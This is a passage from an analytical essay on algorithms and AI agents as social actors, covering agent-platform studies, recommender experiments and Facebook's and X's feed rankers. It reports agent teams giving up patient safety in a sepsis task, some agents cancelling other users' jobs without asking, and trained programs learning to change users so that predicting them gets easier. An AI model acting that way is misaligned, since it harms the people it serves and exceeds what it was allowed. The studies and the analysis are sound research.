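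Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found little that resembled conversation. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the author of the post never commented. Only 3.3% of interactions between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. In 85.6% of threads, no reply received a reply. That last figure probably overstates how little the agents conversed, because the main collection method missed some nested comments and most threads were very short. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found only 13.2% completely flat, though even these longer discussions rarely became deep.

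Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and measured what happened after each of six changes. When the site capped what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. The site later instructed agents not to post just because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48%. They conclude that hard limits work, but that advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist.

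The evidence supports the broad claim that instructions drive much of the activity, but it doesn't support such a neat division. The request not to post without a reason was advice, and it seems to have worked. The same version of the instructions made it agents' top priority to reply to comments on their own posts, yet afterwards they took part in slightly fewer of the threads they had started. It also included an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly, and only four days of data follow the last change.

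### Who wrote the strangest posts?

The posts that made Moltbook famous may not have come from agents acting on their own. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while human prompting should make the intervals irregular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second. None of six famous themes, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account.

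However, irregular timing is doubtful evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts kept irregular hours, including one whose typical gap between actions was about a hundredth of a second, too short for any person. Their measure differs slightly from Ning Li's because it counts comments as well as posts. A more direct problem is that Moltbook changed its recommended schedule from every four hours to every half hour on 5 February, midway through the period Li studied. An agent that posted at every visit, with five four-hour gaps before the change and twenty half-hour gaps after it, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced despite following its instructions exactly.

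The paper's other main evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Posts about Crustafarianism became 2.9 times less common, which might mean they had depended on people's efforts. But the phrase "my human", which the paper traces to Moltbook's own instructions, became 3.9 times less common. A decline after the shutdown therefore doesn't show whether the source was human or automated. The paper is also inconsistent about whether human-run or scheduled accounts came back first.

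Other evidence of human involvement is stronger than the timing analysis. Ning Li recounts that the news site 404 Media found a security flaw that let people post as any agent, and that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. There is thus no good evidence that the agents founded a religion unprompted. Still, De Marzo and colleagues point out that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people wrote most of Moltbook.

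### Teams with a shared task

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, agents in a team share a goal, and researchers can give the same task to a single agent to see what working in a group changes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Doing both was impossible, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

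Teams usually gave up more than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For the two least capable models, the gap was 1 and 5 points. The pattern changed when the agents built a news recommender, which was similar to the feed ranker but smaller. They had to attract views while keeping misinformation out of the top 50 articles, although ranking by views alone would have filled 72% of the list with it. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm that tests one agent therefore learns little about how a team of agents will behave.

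Srinivasan and colleagues explain the sepsis result by *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer finished its own part, and often none of them ran the whole program to see whether patients would die. Those that noticed a problem were more likely to leave it to someone else. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, holding consistently for only one model. The language model that judged the agents' behaviour was given each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations.

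Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code.

This is better evidence of a group effect than anything from Moltbook, because the model and the task stayed the same and only the organisation changed. No one told the agents to neglect the patients, but people designed the team, including the rule that programmers could not contact one another, so the result reflects that design as much as it reflects the agents.

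### Agents with different users

The LLM agent among the five test systems works for one person, and it will increasingly meet agents that work for others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios where several users wanted a share of something limited. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

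| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The request was nearly always sent, but in a third to a half of cases the agent that placed the order had not yet processed it. Part of the coordinator's advantage therefore came from having everyone's wishes from the start.

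When 16 agents shared the computing budget, only 10% of those running on Claude Sonnet 5 ever did anything, compared with 66% in groups of four. Agents running on other companies' models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, but Opus 5 agents never did. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not send messages and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes.

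Different measures helped in different settings. In the computing-budget task, adding an agent to direct the others, told to put the most valuable jobs first, raised results above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight. For the personal assistants, letting only one lead agent place the order barely helped, but blocking the order until that agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate from 71% to 95%. A clinic can give such instructions to every agent that uses its calendar. However, Paliskara and colleagues note that a team lead may not be available where agents come together on their own, as they might when several people's assistants try to book the same restaurant table.

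## How learning systems produce effects nobody intended

People's actions had unintended effects long before learning systems existed. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions often lead to results nobody expected. People may not know enough to foresee the result, or they may wrongly assume that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider any others, or feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it is about. Merton's example was Marx, whose prediction that workers would grow ever poorer encouraged them to organise, which slowed the process he had predicted.

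All five reasons apply to human planners with no machine in sight. What learning systems change is how such effects come about.

### Four histories of one effect

Merton wrote about *unanticipated* effects, which differ from unintended ones. A dentist anticipates that drilling will hurt but does not intend the pain. Merton himself and other writers later used the two words interchangeably, which hides the difference between a firm that could not foresee a harm and one that foresaw it and went ahead.

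Suppose the maker of a spam filter also sells office software, and a rival's newsletters keep landing in the junk folder. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

- Unforeseen: the newsletters happen to resemble junk mail, and nobody at the firm thought of it.
- Foreseen but not aimed at: tests showed that the filter would lose some genuine newsletters, and the firm accepted this as the price of catching more junk.
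- Discovered and then tolerated: the rival complained, and the firm confirmed the fault but left it alone.
- Aimed at but denied: someone at the firm labelled the rival's newsletters as junk in the training data, and the firm calls it an accident.

The claim that learning systems are autonomous social agents assumes that designers did not intend some of the systems' effects. Unforeseen effects support this assumption, as do effects that designers foresaw but did not intend, but effects that somebody intended and then denied intending do not.

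Tolerated effects are harder to classify. The misplaced newsletters are unintended when the complaint arrives, and may still be unintended a year later if the firm simply hasn't fixed the filter. But by then the firm is choosing to leave the fault in place, so it can hardly cite the fault as a sign that the filter has escaped its control. If it leaves the filter alone because the fault hurts the rival, the effect has become an aim. Much of the argument over Facebook's 2018 ranking change is about whether the company tolerated the change's effects.

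All four cases look the same from outside. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of what people knew, such as test reports, complaints and the dates when someone read them. Even then, an engineer may have foreseen an effect that the manager who approved the product did not.

### A proxy that departs from the goal

American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a score then used nationwide, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they also knew what data went into the score and what it predicted.

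The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records don't contain a figure for need, so the manufacturer used a proxy, the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The choice was understandable, since sicker people usually cost more and the programme was partly intended to save money. The hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

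The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. To explain this difference in costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A fairly healthy White patient and a sicker Black patient could therefore get the same score, even though race was not among the inputs.

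To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients who were automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group. Doctors corrected hardly any of the original bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation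 that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that these findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. But the manufacturer confirmed that algorithm's bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias by one measure. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the same case and shows that the bias also depends on which risk factors go into the score.

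Nobody seems to have intended the disparity, so the case supports the premise about unintended effects. The disparity was foreseeable, though, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The case is also weak evidence that the score is an agent. Hospitals' spending was already unequal, people chose to predict spending, and training produced a score that reflected the inequality. Chatbots that learn flattery from users' ratings have a similar problem, because a rating measures whether an answer pleased someone as well as whether it was good.

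### Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. If she defaults, the prediction will appear correct in the bank's records.

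Predictions that influence the outcome they predict are called *performative*. In an invented example, an events website uses a program to forecast attendance at a monthly street market. Without a forecast, an average of 10,000 people would come. People like a busy market, so every two visitors in the forecast attract one more. In thousands, the average attendance is therefore 10 plus half the forecast. The program starts by forecasting zero, and each month it retrains on the results so that its next forecast equals the average attendance under the last one.

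| Round | Forecast (thousands) | Average attendance (thousands) | Gap (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The gap halves every round. The website's staff have good reason to think the program is learning how popular the market is, but half of the eventual crowd comes because of the forecast. No one chose the figure of 20,000, which results from how many people would have come anyway and how strongly people respond to the forecast, which the staff may never have known.

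Perdomo and colleagues describe this with two definitions. Ordinarily, a designer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. When predictions are performative, each model has to face the data that its own use produces. Its average error on those data is its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings; in the market example, the only setting is the forecast. *D*(θ) is the distribution of outcomes when people use a model with those settings, and ℓ measures the error on a single outcome *Z*, for example by squaring the difference between forecast and attendance. A model is at a *stable point* if no other model would do better on the data this one produces, so that retraining returns the same model. For the market, the stable forecast *f* satisfies *f* = 10 + *f*/2, so *f* = 20.

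Retraining does not always settle down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates the main theorem, which is that retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point if the error function is smooth and curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For the market forecasts, with squared error, the second condition means that each extra visitor in the forecast must change attendance by less than one visitor. If each forecast visitor attracted exactly one more, the forecasts would rise from 0 to 10, 20, 30 and so on without limit. If each kept one person at home, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 10 for ever, because a forecast of 10 would empty the market. This is Merton's self-defeating prediction, repeated monthly. Pricing programs that reach high prices without an instruction to collude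 also learn from data that they helped to create, though their rivals' programs are adjusting too.

A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 62% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 65%, because the coin then lands heads 65% of the time (62 + 15 × 0.2). A forecast of 70% overstates the chance of heads, which rises only to 66%. Yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.2260 compared with 0.2275, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

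Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the best models lie close together under fairly strict conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that the two models can be far apart in general, and develops methods that reduce performative risk directly. These methods are an improvement for a decision-maker who wants fewer errors. But whereas plain retraining ignores the program's influence on the world, they use that influence to lower the risk. In the coin example, they would exaggerate. If they are predicting a person, they might lower the risk by making her more predictable.

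### Users who become easier to predict

A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its predictions by learning more about its users or by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a program to change its users. In the paper's sense, a program has an *incentive* to do something if doing it would improve the program's score, even if the program doesn't want anything. The incentive is hidden if training would not lead the program to act on it, and revealed if training would.

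In the simplest test, a program guessed two random numbers each round. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But if the program guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad guess in one round made the next one easier. Ordinary training, which corrects a program after each guess, kept the guesses near zero.

The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The score still measured accuracy. With enough copies, the programs often learned to make the bad guess, because copies that happened to make it faced easier numbers afterwards and were less likely to be replaced. In a second test, a program could give up some reward in one round to gain more in the next. A common learning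 method did this persistently in three of five runs, even without an outer loop, although its objective covered only the current round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, a recommender trained with the outer loop changed its users more than one with ordinary training if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

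The experiment compares how much two ways of training add to changes in simulated readers. The researchers wrote those changes into the simulation, so the experiment does not show that real readers change in these ways. The result held only under certain assumptions about the users, including that they joined or left the service faster than their interests changed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when a recommender's objective covers a whole series of choices instead of just the next one. Their users were also simulated. All the users began with similar tastes, which drifted towards whatever they expected to be offered. Users with certain other tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them more reliably. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, while another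 maximised engagement over the whole series. A third also had an objective covering the whole series, but with a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes and from the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random.

The researchers then gave each item that users chose three scores, one based on the users' tastes at the time and one on each of the two reference tastes.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under random items |
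|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the long-run objective got the most engagement, but with items that users would have found worthless at the start. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can change people without a long-run objective. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by nearly a third.

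This too is a simulation. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the set-up so that the long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The two papers show that ordinary objectives can reward changing the user. This is a good reason to look for the effect on real platforms, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs there.

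It is also unclear which changes count as harm. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some changes in their tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. If a recommender cured this dislike, a comparison with random recommendations would flag the change, even though the researcher wanted it. Ashton and Franklin argue that telling manipulation from help requires knowing which preferences a person wants to have, and that causal analysis alone cannot supply this knowledge.

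### The attribution test

When users and a program change together, Ashton and Franklin note, it becomes difficult to know whether the program has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the program has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Records of what happened rarely settle the question. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader, includes an article in which Kusner and Loftus explain why: many different causal stories can fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. An *attribution test* is a comparison that changes one possible cause of an effect and keeps the others as they were. For learning systems there are three to make:

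- Switch the algorithm: give the same people the same posts, songs or prices by another method, such as date order or random choice.
- Vary the users: run the same program with different people.
- Vary the designer's instructions: change the objective, the weights or the method of training.

The measured effect of an algorithm depends on what replaces it. In the market example, taking the forecast off the website would halve attendance. Replacing the settled program with next month's retrained version would change nothing, because both forecast 20,000, so comparing only those two versions would miss the program's effect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of retraining a system from the effect of deploying it at all, and notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework cannot express the latter. For a feed there may be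 no neutral substitute, since posts have to appear in some order and date order favours whoever posts most.

The most informative comparison in the health-care case changed the target the model was trained to predict but kept the same patients, data and type of model. The Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, so the choice of target caused that difference. Krueger and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiments, but changed the training method. A designer who adds an outer loop to save time also changes which behaviour the system learns, perhaps without realising it.

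These comparisons do not always divide an effect into shares. In a hypothetical forum, calm users have 2 arguments a day when posts appear in date order, and quarrelsome users have 4. With a feed ranker, the figures rise to 3 and 15. The quarrelsome users with the ranker therefore have 13 more arguments a day than the calm users without it. The ranker alone accounts for 1 of these and the difference in users alone for 2. The other 10 occur only when the ranker and quarrelsome users are combined, so they cannot be meaningfully divided between the two. If the firm can cut the 15 arguments to 5 by changing a weight in the ranker, knowing that is probably more useful than dividing the blame.

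### Causes and authors

Showing that an effect would not have occurred without an algorithm is not enough to attribute the effect to the algorithm as an autonomous social agent. If switching the algorithm makes the effect disappear, the algorithm was a cause of it. But a stiff hydraulic door-closer was also a cause of Latour's grandmother being kept out of a building, and few people would say that the door-closer authored her exclusion.

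The system must also produce the effect because the effect helps it meet its objective. The third condition in *Discovering Agents* is similar, requiring that a system's policy stop adapting once its decisions no longer have consequences. By this standard the market forecaster is not an author. It never tests forecasts to see how many people they attract, and the extra visitors are a by-product of fitting last month's numbers. The disparity in the health-care score was also a by-product.

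Krueger and colleagues' outer loop comes closer. As a remedy, they kept moving the copies between separate runs of the test, so that a different copy got the benefit of a bad guess. The bad guesses fell almost to the level of ordinary training, which suggests that the programs had been making them because they brought a later benefit. The remedy did not work for the simulated news recommender, so it is less clear that changing the users was a means to accuracy in that case.

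Even in the simple test, no single copy had to work out that a bad guess would help it. Selection kept the copies that guessed badly, so if the result had an author, it was the copies and the outer loop together, and people had added the loop. The long-run recommender is a stronger candidate for authorship, because its training rewarded engagement that depended on how users' tastes had changed. It would still be an author only in the thin sense. It need not represent tastes as something that matters to the people who have them, and somebody chose to reward long-run engagement. That person may not have meant to change anyone's tastes, but now that these results have appeared, the change would be hard to call unforeseen.

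## Evidence from social media feeds

Attribution tests are fairly easy to run on social media feeds, because a researcher can reorder the posts one person sees without changing anyone else's feed. But a feed ranker also influences what people write, which reordering a few feeds does not reveal. The best evidence of this influence comes from a change Facebook made for all its users at once.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

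In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would change how it ranked posts to encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He said research had found that passive viewing, especially of videos, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and that he expected users to spend less time on the platform. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* describes a less public aim, based on internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. They hoped the new ranking would reverse the decline.

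The company measured its success in points: one for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multiplication, a post with ten significant comments would earn 300 points, more than a holiday photo with 200 likes. As Hagey and Horwitz describe the system, a comment earned the same points whether it was congratulatory or insulting.

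The change largely worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users surveyed that summer told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

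In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported internally that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The party's team explicitly attributed the shift to Facebook's new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

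All of these witnesses had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its own nastiness. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain it without any change in ranking. The complaints are more credible because they came from several countries and because Facebook's own data scientists agreed with them, concluding that the heavy weight on reshared posts was giving angry voices more prominence.

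The 2018 change varied the designer's instructions, but it was a limited test of attribution because it had no control group and politics was changing at the same time. Staff later ran more informative tests. Part of the new ranking boosted posts that were likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. When staff reduced this boost for posts about health and civic matters, less false content spread. So, at least for false content, the boost was a cause of the spread, and staff could remove it.

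A former employee, James Barnes, said that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. If he is right, Facebook did not foresee the anger, but its data scientists soon warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting the spread of posts that reached people through long chains of strangers. In spring 2020 the company reduced the boost for health and civic posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the reduction to other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions the company was trying to increase.

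By then Facebook's leadership knew about the harm, had a partial remedy and had decided how much engagement it would give up to use it. Nothing in the reported documents suggests that anyone wanted angrier politics, so the effect was still unintended. But the company was now tolerating it in much of the feed. Nearly a year and a half later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

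Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded to the report: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* includes a fuller statement, in which the company added that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. Both points may be true, but the accusation in the documents is narrower. It is that the ranking rewarded anger and that the company knew it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering this when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to deal with it, which suggests the effect was not a complete surprise.

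### Turning X's algorithm on and off

On X, users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment in summer 2023 without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, roughly three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed. The experiment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and compared each group with similar users who kept their original feed.

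| Outcome after seven weeks | Effect of turning the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of turning it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
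| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party and its supporters). The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists' posts made up 27.3% of the ranked feed and 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. People who were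 new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Activists' posts also appear in their followers' chronological feeds, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in their chronological feed by nine percentage points.

This account is plausible but rests on fairly few people. The 4.7-point and 5.5-point effects come from the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, and the true change in policy priorities could be from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The result for conservative accounts comes from two groups of about 280, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusual, since X shows the ranked feed by default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits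 did not remove the difference between turning the ranked feed on and turning it off, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have contributed.

Even so, the experiment is a strong test of whether the algorithm caused the shift in opinion. It switched the algorithm, and random assignment made the users otherwise comparable, so the ranked feed very probably did cause the shift. Users also contributed by deciding whom to follow. The experiment did not vary the designer's instructions. It tested the weights, the training data and the supply of posts together, so it cannot show which of them favoured conservative posts.

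The study also does not show what X's owner, Elon Musk, intended. He had bought the platform the year before and endorsed Trump a year later, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranked feed already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. If so, the ranker caused the change in opinions but was not its author in the thin sense, because its objective rewarded clicks and replies regardless of how anyone felt about Trump.

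Later audits leave the question open. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts for users of every political type, which suggests a general tilt rather than a response to each reader's tastes. A deliberate decision could produce such a tilt, but so could a large supply of engaging conservative posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code that the company published in 2025, tracing each decision behind the timeline that users see back to the part of the program that makes it. At 13 points the trail ended in a model, service, list or setting that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. A deliberate tilt could therefore exist without appearing in the published code.

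### No change in attitudes on Meta's platforms

The experiment on X seems to conflict with a larger body of research on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which academics conducted with the platforms' owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and the content they saw changed considerably. Both platforms showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while Facebook showed them fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends. Yet after three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

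Other experiments in the collaboration also found no political effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the "echo chamber" explanation by showing people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Another experiment showed people fewer reshared posts, and this did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* The reshare result is especially striking because Facebook's data scientists had identified reshares as a main channel for angry and false posts.

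These are also attribution tests that switched the algorithm. They are strong evidence that people would not soon become less polarised if a platform stopped ranking their feeds. They are weaker evidence that ranking has never had political effects, because nearly everyone in them had presumably used a ranked feed for years, and turning the algorithm off also changed nothing on X.

The experiments with null results also did not test whether ranking changes what people post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that a ranker can influence attitudes indirectly by rewarding people for producing certain kinds of content. Suppose a Polish voter follows the party that went 80% negative, and a researcher switches her feed to chronological order. She will still read the party's negative posts,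 because the party writes for millions of people whose feeds are ranked. To measure this effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or communities and leave others as they were.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues' study compares what Twitter's ranker selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including what emotions it expressed and whether the user wanted to see more like it.

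The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and among political tweets the difference was 0.75. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24, and made readers feel slightly worse about those opponents. Overall, users liked the ranked tweets a little better than the recent ones, but they liked the ranker's political tweets less, by 0.18.

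Time spent on the platform is a good example of a proxy that departs from the goal. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time there with the ranked feed, so the ranker succeeded by that measure. But the political content that held people's attention was often not what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets according to that person's stated wishes and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

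Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one keeps the reader and the accounts she follows the same, so the extra anger must come from the ranking. Sorting tweets by readers' stated wishes also changes the objective, and shows that a different decision by the designer would have removed much of the anger. Attacks on opponents remained, which suggests that readers' own preferences account for some of the hostility. This second comparison is limited, however, because the engagement ranker had already selected about half of the available tweets. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The first comparison may understate the ranker's influence, since readers could have discovered some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed.

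### Moving hostile posts up and down

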